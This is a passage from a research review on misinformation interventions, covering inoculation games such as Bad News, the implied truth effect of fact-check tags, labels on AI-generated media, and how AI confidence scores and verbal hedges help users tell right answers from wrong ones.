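The reanalyses draw on different experiments. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's covers two games, while Simchon and colleagues' includes videos, which may work better. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Tom Stafford is also concerned that all 33 experiments in Simchon and colleagues' later reanalysis come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to recognize, combining them makes the result more precise but not more trustworthy. Stafford knows of no such flaw and became somewhat more convinced that inoculation works.

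Stafford also cites the experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong as independent evidence that inoculation only makes people skeptical. The experiments are weak evidence for that because they tested Facebook posts rather than inoculation games and did not use signal detection theory.

Few researchers outside the group have tested Bad News, but their tests are more relevant. The Canadian experiment found no improvement in discernment, and neither did one with 282 Americans by Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023). An Indian study by Iyengar and colleagues (2023) found a fairly large improvement of 0.45 standard deviations.

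Results also depend heavily on which headlines people rate. In the first Bad News study, the researchers wrote the false items themselves, so players could not be sure about them. The true items came from major news events, and players rated them close to the top of the scale even before the game. If the game only made people doubt whatever they were unsure of, it would lower belief in the false items but not the true ones, and AUC would rise. The same players might then doubt an unfamiliar true story as much as an unfamiliar false one. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham use this ceiling effect to explain why AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91.

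In another of the reanalyzed experiments, players who rated one set of headlines became clearly more cautious after playing the game Bad News, while players who rated a second set hardly changed. A reanalysis could therefore find a large shift in caution or none, depending on which headlines its experiments used.

The false items in these studies often illustrate the techniques that the game teaches. This is a sensible way to test whether players learned the lesson, but it may overstate how much the lesson helps elsewhere, because true stories in reputable newspapers can also be polarizing or emotional. A player who learned to distrust emotional language would do well on a test in which only the false items were emotional, but would do worse at judging ordinary news.

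The order of the headlines can also skew the results. In the Indian study, 1,002 people rated one set of headlines before Bad News and a different set afterward, and everyone got the sets in the same order. If the second set was easier, people would have seemed to improve without learning anything. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) repeated the study with 150 Indian participants and showed about half of them the sets in reverse order, a method called counterbalancing. Average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and caution did not reliably change either.

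But their data count against the explanation they set out to test. The 74 participants who saw the headlines in the original order did not improve either, though they should have if an easier second set had caused the original gain. Something else must explain why the two studies' results differed. The headlines were older by the second study, and its participants came from an online panel instead of universities.

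Seabrooke and colleagues' study is also less decisive than it looks. Each test contained only two true headlines and six false ones, so each person's AUC is based on 12 true-false pairs. With 150 participants, the result is compatible with an improvement of up to about 0.1 standard deviations. That is far below the 0.45 reported in the original Indian study, but it means the game may still help a little. Their paper appeared two months after Simchon and colleagues' reanalysis and does not discuss it.

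The reanalyses also handle ratings differently. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated an AUC for each person from the full seven-point scale. The 30-experiment analysis reduced each scale to two categories, true and false. Where a scale had a midpoint, such as 4 out of 7, the researchers treated midpoint ratings as missing and then dropped participants with missing ratings. In all, they lost 28% of participants. Those who chose the midpoint were presumably unsure, and a lesson might have helped them most. Pfänder and Altay plan to drop only the midpoint ratings and keep the people who gave them.

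Axelsson and colleagues (2024) had 516 Swedish students play Bad News in class, and their average AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91. Seabrooke and colleagues put this gain at 0.06 standard deviations and call it negligible, but that figure can't be right. A rise of 0.04 equals 0.06 standard deviations only if the students' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.67, and scores between 0 and 1 can't vary that much. In the first Bad News study, a rise of 0.03 equaled 0.17 standard deviations, so the Swedish gain was probably at least that large. A better reason to doubt the gain is that the study had no comparison group.

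Inoculation can have a narrow effect. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, people who received an inoculation focused on accuracy became slightly better, by 0.11 standard deviations, at judging false statements that supported delaying climate action. Their judgments of true statements, and of false statements that supported action, stayed about the same. Blanket skepticism would have lowered belief in all three kinds of statement. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

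The evidence suggests that inoculation makes people slightly more discerning at best. The games probably also make people more cautious, at least right after they play and with some headlines. The evidence that videos avoid this side effect comes mainly from experiments by the researchers who favor videos.

### Practice with feedback

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that Bad News may fail because it spends much more time on the signs of fake news than on the signs of true news. They also doubt that explicit rules are the best way to teach people to tell the two apart. In earlier work by members of the same team, people judged headlines better than chance even though they said they were mostly guessing or going by intuition. People may learn this kind of judgment better from many examples, with the right answer after each one, than from a list of techniques.

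Leder and colleagues (2024) tried something close to this by adding feedback exercises to Bad News. In an experiment with 2,558 people, discernment improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who played the game and did the exercises, but did not reliably change among those who only played. Caution rose by 0.16 standard deviations with the exercises and 0.35 without them, so the exercises may have prevented about half of this side effect.

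In another of their experiments, with 882 people, discernment rose by 0.19 standard deviations and caution fell by 0.10. People who become both more accepting and more accurate can't just be doubting everything. But that experiment had no comparison group, and a similar one with 419 people found no reliable change in either measure. Seabrooke and colleagues consider the gains from feedback negligible. The gains are small, but it is fairer to compare them with the results of the game on its own, which made people more cautious but not reliably more discerning.

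The 30-experiment analysis found no benefit from feedback alone, but only 57 of its participants had received feedback alone. Training by example had a clearer effect in Seabrooke, Pattni and Higham (2025), where it markedly improved people's ability to tell images of real faces from AI-generated ones.

Financial incentives may also help. In the 30-experiment analysis, they improved discernment and left caution unchanged among the 1,246 people who received them. Nobody had taught them anything about news, so they must already have been able to judge it better than they usually did. Some mistakes about news seem to come from a lack of effort, which more lessons in spotting fakes would not fix.

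### From headlines to AI answers

The research on news gives good reason to expect side effects from general warnings about AI. Telling people that a kind of information is often false, without saying which items are false, can make them doubt the true ones too. Students rejected many more right answers after the Estonian lesson on ChatGPT, which fits that pattern. Researchers can also easily miss the problem, as the early studies of the games measured responses to true news and then left them out or set them aside.

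Urging people to be cautious may do less harm with AI than with news, because people tend to start out slightly too skeptical of news, but in several experiments they were too willing to accept an AI's answers.

People also ask for AI answers, so wrongly rejecting one can do more harm than wrongly rejecting a headline. A reader who scrolls past a true headline may lose very little, but a person who rejects a chatbot's correct advice on fixing a boiler still has a broken boiler. But a person who needs the answer has a reason to think about it carefully, as participants did when researchers paid them to judge news correctly. People who had to ask may also know less about the subject than they know about politics.

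News comes from many outlets, and readers can learn to trust some more than others. A chatbot's right and wrong answers come from the same source in the same style, so a user who lowers their opinion of that source will doubt all of them. Clayton and colleagues removed the names of outlets from their headlines, which makes their experiment more like using a chatbot than reading a newspaper. One advantage of a single source is that a person who uses the same chatbot every day could learn from feedback where it tends to fail.

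Most of what Bad News teaches probably won't help with AI answers. It covers tricks people use to mislead, such as trolling, discrediting opponents and using emotional language. When a chatbot gets a date wrong or invents a citation, the sentence usually contains none of these tricks and looks like the correct sentences around it, so looking for them won't help a user spot the error.

The news experiments also generally measured what people believed after seeing a headline, not what they could find out by checking. An AI user can often open a cited page, run code or redo a calculation, so a warning that prompts such checks could do more good than these experiments suggest.

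## What do people infer about content that carries no warning or label?

Fact-checkers' tags lower belief in the false stories that carry them, but fact-checkers can't tag every false story. When readers see tags on some stories, they may assume that somebody checked the untagged ones and found them true. In this implied truth effect, people believe content without a warning more because other content carries one.

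Several experiments have found this effect, though it is usually small and some have not found it. Trusting a story more because it has no tag is sometimes reasonable, since a missing tag can be real evidence that the story is true. Labels that mark content as made by AI are also open to misreading. They describe where the content came from, but many people treat them as a judgment of whether it is true.

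### Tags on some of the false headlines

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named the effect and tested it in two experiments with 6,839 Americans. In the first, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false political headlines, formatted as Facebook posts. A control group saw no tags. Everyone else saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election, on six of the false headlines.

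On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of tagged headlines was 0.187, compared with 0.220 for false headlines in the control group. Untagged headlines were rated higher than in the control group, at 0.229 versus 0.220 for false ones and 0.542 versus 0.530 for true ones. These increases are only about a third as large as the drop for tagged headlines, but with more than 126,000 ratings they are unlikely to be due to chance.

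People became slightly more willing to believe untagged headlines, and the increase was about the same for true and false ones. The gap between the average ratings of true and false headlines was 0.313 among untagged headlines and 0.310 in the control group, so people became no better or worse at telling them apart. This slight, general increase in belief is the opposite of blanket skepticism.

Many participants may not have noticed or understood the tag. For the second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues stamped "FALSE" in red across the picture. They asked 1,568 people who were willing to share political content whether they would consider sharing each of 16 true and 16 false headlines. They also told participants that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, and explained what a stamp or a missing stamp meant. One group saw no stamps, a second saw "FALSE" on 12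 of the false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the true ones. The table gives the share of headlines that people would consider sharing.

| | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
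| True headlines with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |

The "FALSE" stamps nearly halved sharing of the headlines that carried them, but raised sharing of unstamped false headlines by 6.4 percentage points. This time the implied truth effect was somewhat larger for false headlines than for true ones. Adding the "TRUE" stamps removed the effect and slightly reversed it.

Participants' own explanations fit these results. When only false headlines carried stamps, 38% of people thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped ones, compared with 16% when there were stamps for both true and false headlines.

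### Why a missing tag is evidence

Suppose that 50 of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers tag 25 of those. Of the 75 headlines left without a tag, 25 are false, so the chance that an untagged headline is false has dropped from 50% to 33%. More generally, if a share p of headlines is false and fact-checkers tag a share s of the false ones, then

chance that an untagged headline is false = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

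The top of the fraction is the share of all headlines that are false and untagged, and the bottom is the share of all headlines that are untagged. The formula assumes that fact-checkers never tag a true headline. Pennycook and colleagues worked through a version that allows for checkers' errors and again found that a reader who follows Bayes' rule should believe untagged headlines more.

| Share of false headlines that carry a tag | Untagged headlines that are false, if half of all headlines are false | Untagged headlines that are false, if a tenth are |
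|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 47% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% | 5% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% |

A missing tag means little when fact-checkers cover few of the false headlines, and a lot when they cover most of them.

The first experiment matches the example exactly. Half the headlines were false and half of those carried tags, which left 6 false headlines among the 18 untagged ones. In the second experiment, when only false headlines carried stamps, 4 of the 20 unstamped headlines (20%) were false, compared with 50% in the control group. People who trusted unstamped headlines more were therefore right to do so, and the researchers had given them the information they needed to work this out.

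The same reasoning applies to the best level of caution, which depends on the odds that an item is false. Tagging a share s of the false headlines multiplies those odds by 1 − s for untagged headlines. If fact-checkers tag half of the false headlines, a reader with a discernment (d′) of 1.03 should lower their caution (c) by about 0.67 for untagged ones. This reader would then believe more true headlines and more false ones, as participants did.

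Tagging true headlines as well removes the reason to be more lenient toward untagged ones. If fact-checkers also tag 25 of the 50 true headlines, 25 of the 50 headlines left untagged are false, so the chance that an untagged headline is false returns to 50%. In general, if a share p of headlines is false and fact-checkers tag a share s of both true and false headlines, that chance is p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − s)], which equals p. This works only if fact-checkers cover true and false headlines at the same rate. If they tag a larger share of the false ones, a missing tag is still some evidence that a headline is true, and if they tag a larger share of the true ones, it is a reason for doubt.

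Even at equal rates, "TRUE" stamps reduced sharing of unstamped true headlines in the second experiment (35.2%, against 40.9% in the control group). The formula does not explain this drop. Perhaps an unstamped headline looks inferior next to a verified one, or people worry about how sharing it would look. On a platform that verified only large news outlets, this effect would reduce sharing of accurate reports from everyone else.

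### When the inference does harm

Readers who overestimate how many false headlines fact-checkers tag will trust untagged headlines too much. For example, a reader might know that half of all headlines are false and have no other way to judge them. If this reader thinks that tags cover three-quarters of the false headlines, they should consider an untagged headline 80% likely to be true. But if the tags cover only 10%, the reader gives nine in ten false headlines an 80% chance of being true and the tagged ones no chance, for an average of 72%. Without tags, the average would be 50%.

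For such a reader, tags raise average belief in false headlines whenever the true coverage is less than p times the coverage the reader imagines, which here is 0.5 × 75%, or 37.5%. Tags do not have this effect on a reader who knows the true coverage, s, because s is always larger than p times s. Telling people how few stories fact-checkers check should therefore reduce the harm, although Pennycook and colleagues did not test this.

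Pennycook and colleagues give reasons to expect that real platforms will tag only a small share of false stories. Inventing a false story takes much less work than checking one. A leaked Facebook email from 2017 indicated that a "disputed" tag took more than three days to appear on a false story. Fact-checkers also tend to tag only blatant falsehoods, so a misleading account of real events might seem more credible because invented stories are tagged and it is not.

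They estimate that warnings would increase average belief in false news, and its spread, if fewer than about a third of false headlines carried one. The sharing figures give a threshold of 32%, but the ratings in the first experiment give only about 21%. Both thresholds assume that the implied truth effect stays the same size when fewer headlines carry warnings. The effect would probably shrink if people noticed how rare the warnings were.

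When some false headlines carry warnings, people believe the unmarked headlines more, whether they are true or false. In the second experiment, discernment between true and false headlines (d′, counting willingness to share as acceptance) was 0.30 in the control group. With "FALSE" stamps, it was 0.21 for the unstamped headlines but 0.66 for all headlines. With both "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps, it was 0.79 for all headlines. The stamps more than doubled overall discernment despite the implied truth effect, because readers could rely on the fact-checkers' judgment instead of their own.

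If people reacted to the stamps the same way when fewer false headlines carried them, overall d′ would stay above 0.30 as long as at least 16% of false headlines were stamped. With 16% to 32% stamped, people would share more false headlines than without stamps but be better overall at telling true from false. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to share a false story than to hold back a true one.

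The effect is easy to miss in a smaller experiment. Clayton and colleagues found that tags on other headlines did not reliably change belief in true headlines, which had no tags. But a rise like the one in Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment would have been less than 0.04 points on Clayton and colleagues' four-point scale, so their result is weak evidence against the effect.

People might make a similar inference within a single text. One person who tried *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a tool that highlights fallacies on web pages, said that people may assume everything without a highlight is fine.

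### Obeying an alarm and trusting its silence

Engineers met the same problem with alarms. An operator has to decide separately whether to act when the alarm sounds and whether to relax when it doesn't. *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) summarizes research on these two decisions. It calls acting on an alarm "compliance" and assuming all is well when no alarm sounds "reliance". This meaning of reliance is much narrower than accepting an AI's output.

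An alarm can also sound when there is no danger or stay silent when there is, and each mistake mostly affects one of the two decisions. In an experiment by Chancey and colleagues (2017), which Zhou and colleagues used as their model, false alarms affected how often people obeyed the alarm but not how much they trusted that silence meant safety. Missed dangers affected that trust but not how often people obeyed the alarm.

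Fact-check tags are rarely applied to accurate content, but most false content goes untagged. It therefore makes sense to believe a tag and to infer little from its absence. An operator whose alarm misses a danger usually finds out when something breaks, and then relies less on the alarm's silence. People who believe an untagged false headline may never learn that it was false, so they may never have a reason to rely less on the absence of a tag.

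An alarm's designer can choose whether it makes more false alarms or more misses, but no setting makes both its flags and its silence as trustworthy as possible. Suppose that half of a set of images are fake and a detector separates them from real ones with a sensitivity (d′) of 2. If it is set to flag 3% of the real images, it catches 55% of the fakes. If it is set to flag 30% of the real images, it catches 93%. Flags are more believable at the first setting, where 95% of flagged images are fake, compared with 76% at the second. But 32% of unflagged images are fake at the first setting, compared with 9% at the second.

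People seem to consider how often a detector raises false alarms when they judge content it hasn't flagged. Zhou and colleagues had 400 people judge whether pictures of faces were real, with predictions from two supposed AI detectors. They told participants that one detector wrongly flagged 30% of real images and the other 3%. Learning that a detector often flagged real images made people more likely to believe it when it called an image real. That inference would be reasonable if the detector were simply set to be too sensitive. But no AI was involved, and half of the images that each "detector" called real were synthetic, so the description participants trusted did not match the predictions.

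### Labels about origin

Labels that mark content as AI-generated describe how it was made, not whether it is accurate. An AI-made picture can illustrate a true report, and a genuine photograph can have a false caption. Yet lawmakers and platforms have adopted these labels partly to fight misinformation.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan report in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* that China has required both visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since September 2025. The rules also penalize people who remove labels or put them on human-made work. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated media that reach the public, particularly deepfakes, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. When Pawelczyk and colleagues wrote, these duties were due to take effect in August 2026. California passed its own disclosure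 law for AI-generated images, video and audio in September 2024. President Biden's 2023 executive order promoted watermarks, but the Trump administration repealed it in 2025.

These rules can't guarantee complete coverage. Most large platforms rely on users to declare AI-generated content (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*). Some platforms also read metadata that AI tools attach to files, but taking a screenshot of an image removes it. People who want to deceive have the most reason to avoid a label, so labels may be missing from the posts that matter most.

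### Do people read "AI-generated" as "false"?

The wording of a label affects how much people doubt a post, but even a neutral label saying how the content was made raises some doubt. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans one social media post each, with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In their first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23, although the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance.

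In the second experiment, the most effective label stated both that the image was AI-generated and that it could mislead people. It lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

Every image in these experiments was misleading, so the experiments can't show whether the labels would also lower belief in true posts. They also can't show what people infer from a missing label, because each person saw only one post.

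Höltervennhoff and colleagues filled both gaps. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images, with six posts for each combination. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI-generated image, and for the last group the researchers deliberately mislabeled a third of the images.

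Labels slightly helped people reject false claims with AI-generated images. People judged these posts correctly 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. When labels were in use, people believed true claims with AI-generated images less often and false claims with human-made images more often. Their belief in true claims with human-made images did not reliably change.

Average discernment (d′) fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them, a small and barely statistically significant drop. Caution (c) did not reliably change, averaging 0.47 across all the groups. People doubted the labeled posts more and some of the unlabeled posts less, which is neither blanket skepticism nor targeted discernment. These effects on overall caution largely canceled out, so a researcher who looked only at c would have concluded that the labels did almost nothing.

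The labels did not prompt people to examine claims more closely, which some advocates hope labels will do. People seem to have used them as a shortcut, and kept doing so even when a third of the images had the wrong label. Even so, about three-quarters of the participants who saw the labels wanted them on real platforms.

In this experiment the shortcut was useless by design, because half of the AI-generated posts and half of the others were true. The researchers had to rewrite the captions of false posts to create enough true ones with AI-generated images, which suggests that true posts with such images were still uncommon on the fact-checking sites they searched. Where most AI-generated images accompany false claims, a reader who treats an AI label as evidence of falsehood will be right more often than wrong. The label could become weaker evidence as honest publishers use more AI. Höltervennhoff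 and colleagues mention a German tabloid that credits an "AI journalist" with 11% of its articles.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two survey experiments in which 11,044 participants judged political news posts. These experiments also found that labels reduced belief in true claims. The labels made AI-generated images seem less authentic, as intended, but they also made people less willing to believe and share the posts.

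In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, a study in China, Lin and Zhang had 433 people rate the credibility of eight science posts about food safety and disease prevention. GPT-4 wrote the posts in the style of the Chinese social network Weibo, and half were false. Some posts carried a randomly assigned red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of correct posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale but raised the credibility of false ones. The reported coefficients seem to imply a rise of about 0.7 points, far larger than the effects in the other experiments on AI labels.

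A change in caution would have moved both ratings in the same direction, so this looks like a real loss of discernment. Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more credible, and as cold, which makes good explanations less credible, though they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that the notice made people unsure, so they answered closer to the middle of the scale. The researchers had chosen correct posts that test readers found credible and false posts that they mostly did not, so this would lower the ratings of correct posts and raise those of false ones.

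Each participant saw posts with and without the AI notice, and may have assumed that humans wrote the posts without it. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the notice from what people inferred when it was missing. It also used only four true and four false posts, so it needs to be repeated before anyone concludes that AI labels make falsehoods more believable.

### Labels that change little

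Some AI labels have hardly any effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans to read a message in favor of a policy that few people had strong views about, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. An AI model had written every message, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told a third group nothing about the author.

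Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The labels did not reliably change how accurate people found the message or whether they would share it. About 95% of participants who saw the AI label believed it, so they had not simply missed it.

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 adults in Britain an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The statement lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but it did not reliably change support for the policy. These results match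 the other study's on persuasion but not on accuracy.

The word "expert" may explain part of the disagreement, since it could offset whatever people dislike about AI authorship. The messages in the American study also relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which gave readers something other than the author to judge. A person looking at a single picture with a short caption has less other information to judge, and may give the label more weight.

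A label that has no effect on belief hasn't necessarily failed. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected any factual errors in the messages, so a reader who trusted a message less because of its label would have become less accurate. But if a label also leaves false messages just as persuasive, it offers little defense against them. Neither study compared true and false messages.

Wang and colleagues also asked people how worried they were about misinformation in online news. The label made no reliable difference, so it did not seem to make people more anxious about news in general. The label reduced perceived accuracy less among people who had first read a short explanation of how AI generates text and images, although the researchers had expected the reverse. Perhaps the label seems less alarming to people who have just learned that AI-written articles are common.

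### What a missing AI label suggests

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether labels on some AI-generated images make other images look more authentic. They showed 877 German Instagram users six news photographs and six AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events shown had really happened. For two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

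Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the images that carried them by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The perceived authenticity of unlabeled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much, with a margin of error from 0.006 to 0.031. It rose by 0.024 for genuine photographs and by 0.011 for AI images, though the increase for AI images could be due to chance. These results don't suggest that people became worse at judging the unlabeled images, but the experiment was too small to compare the two kinds of image reliably.

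If those estimates are right, the labels helped people tell real events from invented ones. Average authenticity ratings fell by about 0.04 for AI images as a whole and rose by 0.024 for genuine photographs, which widened the gap between them by more than 0.06. But this experiment had no genuine photographs with false captions and no AI images that illustrated true reports, so people could treat a label as a verdict on truth and be right. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, where an image's origin was unrelated to its truth, the same strategy led to mistakes.

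The two experiments with 11,044 people also found that partial labeling made unlabeled content seem more authentic. That is a judgment about the content's origin, and doesn't show that people believed the accompanying claims. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured belief and found that participants accepted more false claims with human-made images, even when every AI-generated image carried a label. Those participants correctly concluded that a person had made the picture, but wrongly extended that conclusion to the caption. More complete labeling would not prevent that mistake and might encourage it.

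Other experiments have found little or no spillover. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Altay and Gilardi found none when they tested AI labels on news headlines. *It Works When It Works*, which describes two experiments with political images, found that seeing labeled images had almost no overall effect on how authentic later, unlabeled AI images seemed. The paper attributes this to two effects that canceled out. The labeled images made the unlabeled ones seem more authentic by comparison, but they also made people more skeptical of images in general.

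If that explanation is correct, the same label can cause both blanket skepticism and implied authenticity in the same person, and the balance between them may vary by platform. But splitting a total effect near zero into two opposite effects requires assumptions that random assignment can't check, so the explanation is less certain than the total effect. In the same paper, labels made people think humans had less to do with making an image but didn't change how true they thought it was, so people don't always confuse origin with truth.

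Platforms could also mark genuine content, the equivalent of a "TRUE" stamp. YouTube has begun to display "Captured with a camera" under videos whose metadata confirm it, which Höltervennhoff and colleagues consider a good example. If a platform marked camera footage and AI-generated footage at equal rates, a missing mark would no longer suggest either origin. But viewers who take an AI label to mean "false" may well take a camera label to mean "true". A real video of a flood from ten years ago would get the camera label even if its caption claimed that the flood happened this morning.

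## Which signals from an AI help users tell right answers from wrong ones?

A signal that varies from answer to answer, unlike a fixed disclaimer, can help users identify wrong answers. Examples include a confidence score, a phrase such as "I'm not sure", a highlight on a doubtful passage, and a warning that appears only when the user seems too trusting.

In experiments, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the AI's signals were accurate and checking was easy. Less accurate signals often changed only how cautious people were, and in one experiment people agreed with the AI more often without getting more answers right.

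### How much a second cue can add

Suppose a user can already tell right answers from wrong ones with a d′ of 1.0, and the AI starts showing a confidence score with an AUC of 0.76. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, d′ equals √2 × z(AUC), so the score also has a d′ of about 1.0.

The two cues are independent if, among right answers, the user's impression doesn't predict the score, and the same is true among wrong answers. The best way to combine independent cues is to multiply each by its own d′ and add them. For this sum, the centers of the right-answer and wrong-answer curves are d′₁² + d′₂² apart, and each curve has a standard deviation of √(d′₁² + d′₂²). Dividing the first by the second gives

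combined d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

which here is √2, or 1.41. The user at the start of the 100-answer example, whose d′ was 1.03, would reach 1.44. This user could still accept 81 of the 90 right answers but would accept only about 4.4 of the ten wrong ones, instead of 6. At a cost ratio of 20, the smallest possible loss would fall from 74 points to about 60.

A signal often overlaps with what the user has already noticed. An obscure question, for example, may make both the user and the model unsure. The table shows how much this overlap affects a user with a d′ of 1.0.

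| The signal | Its own d′ | Combined d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the user's impression | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| Partly overlapping (a correlation of 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.15 |
| An exact repeat of the user's impression | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated to correctness, and the user ignores it | 0 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated to correctness, but the user gives it equal weight | 0 | 0.71 |

A useless signal is harmless only if people ignore it. Overlap between the AI's evidence and the user's own can also do harm. In the model Kong and colleagues use, people who overlook this overlap can become less accurate as the AI improves, because a better AI shares more of their evidence, which they then count twice.

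### How informative is a model's confidence?

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each. Researchers can turn these probabilities into a confidence score. They can also ask the model to state its confidence, or ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree.

Confidence scores are usually judged by calibration, which means that answers scored at 80% should be right 80% of the time. A calibrated score can still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC (a measure of how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones) is 0.5, the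 same as random guessing.

In the studies reviewed in one paper, models' confidence distinguished right from wrong answers to realistic factual questions with an AUC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 (a d′ of about 0.7 to 1.5). The paper also simulated a model with well-calibrated confidence and an AUC of 0.71 that gets 25% of questions wrong. To reduce wrong answers to 5%, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%.

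Even the 52% figure understates the problem for users. The bell-curve formulas reproduce it if the 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. About 12% of the answers the model still gave would then be wrong. To cut that to 5%, it would have to withhold about 94% of its right answers.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) reports similar AUCs for two small open models on 5,000 trivia questions, 0.77 for Llama-3-8B and 0.71 for Mistral-7B. The bell curves had clearly unequal widths, so the conditions under which d′ can mislead do occur in real models. Mistral scored higher than Llama on a variant of d′ that allows for unequal widths, but lower on AUC. When Cacioli raised the models' temperature, which makes their output more random, AUC rose while accuracy fell, so a model whose confidence is more informative is not necessarily right more often.

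These figures come from older or smaller models. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models can't separate right answers from errors well enough to avoid the trade-off. They say that avoiding it would take an AUC of 0.95 or more, far above any they had found for questions of this kind. But results for Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon suggest that at least one current model comes close to separating them that well. On the hard factual questions described earlier, it got about 56% right and 1.9% wrong, and declined the other 42%.

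These figures don't include how many of the declined questions the model would have got right. If it could have reached 68% overall, the best score on that leaderboard, then out of every 100 questions it gave 56 of its 68 right answers and 1.9 of its 32 wrong ones. That works out to a d′ of about 2.5 and an AUC of about 0.96. For its AUC to be as low as 0.85, it would have needed the right answer to about 30 of the 42 questions it declined, for a total of 86%, far above any model's score. This estimate assumes bell curves of equal width and covers a single benchmark, but it suggests the older range is out of date for the best models.

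If a model declines to answer when its confidence is low, its confidence is less useful for telling right from wrong among the answers it does give, because most of the remaining errors are ones it made with high confidence. If the estimate of 0.96 is right, the AUC for those answers would be only about 0.84.

Yona and colleagues would rather have models express doubt than refuse to answer. One advantage, which follows from the formula for the best cut-off, is that a hedge lets users choose their own level of caution, whereas a refusal imposes one level on everyone. A nurse can reject a hedged answer about a drug dose that a student would accept for a pub quiz. But this works only if people respond sensibly to hedges.

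### Words of doubt

The way an AI words its confidence strongly affects whether people rely on its answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began "I would answer it's", and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". Some of the differences seem arbitrary, such as 52% for "I'm pretty sure" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident". All these percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences may be due to chance.

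When a model doesn't hedge, users miss much of the information in its confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to estimate the chance that answers from three models were right, using only the question and the model's explanation. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78 (a d′ of about 1.0), while people's estimates had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60 (a d′ of about 0.3).

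In a second set of experiments, the explanations said that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People adjusted their estimates to match. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues assigned these phrases without regard to the model's confidence. Average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and the phrase. Both figures are slightly lower than those for the ordinary explanations in the first experiments. The comparison is rough because different people took part, but it fits the last row of the table above. Giving equal weight to a useless cue would reduce an AUC of 0.59 to about 0.57.

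The researchers then kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiments. This is good evidence that matched hedges can improve discernment, although nobody used a chatbot whose hedges were consistently informative. People who had learned that the phrases reflected the model's confidence might have responded to them more.

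Even so, people did not answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly in the matched cases. They mostly lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Recognizing a doubtful answer helps little if the user doesn't know a better one and can't look it up.

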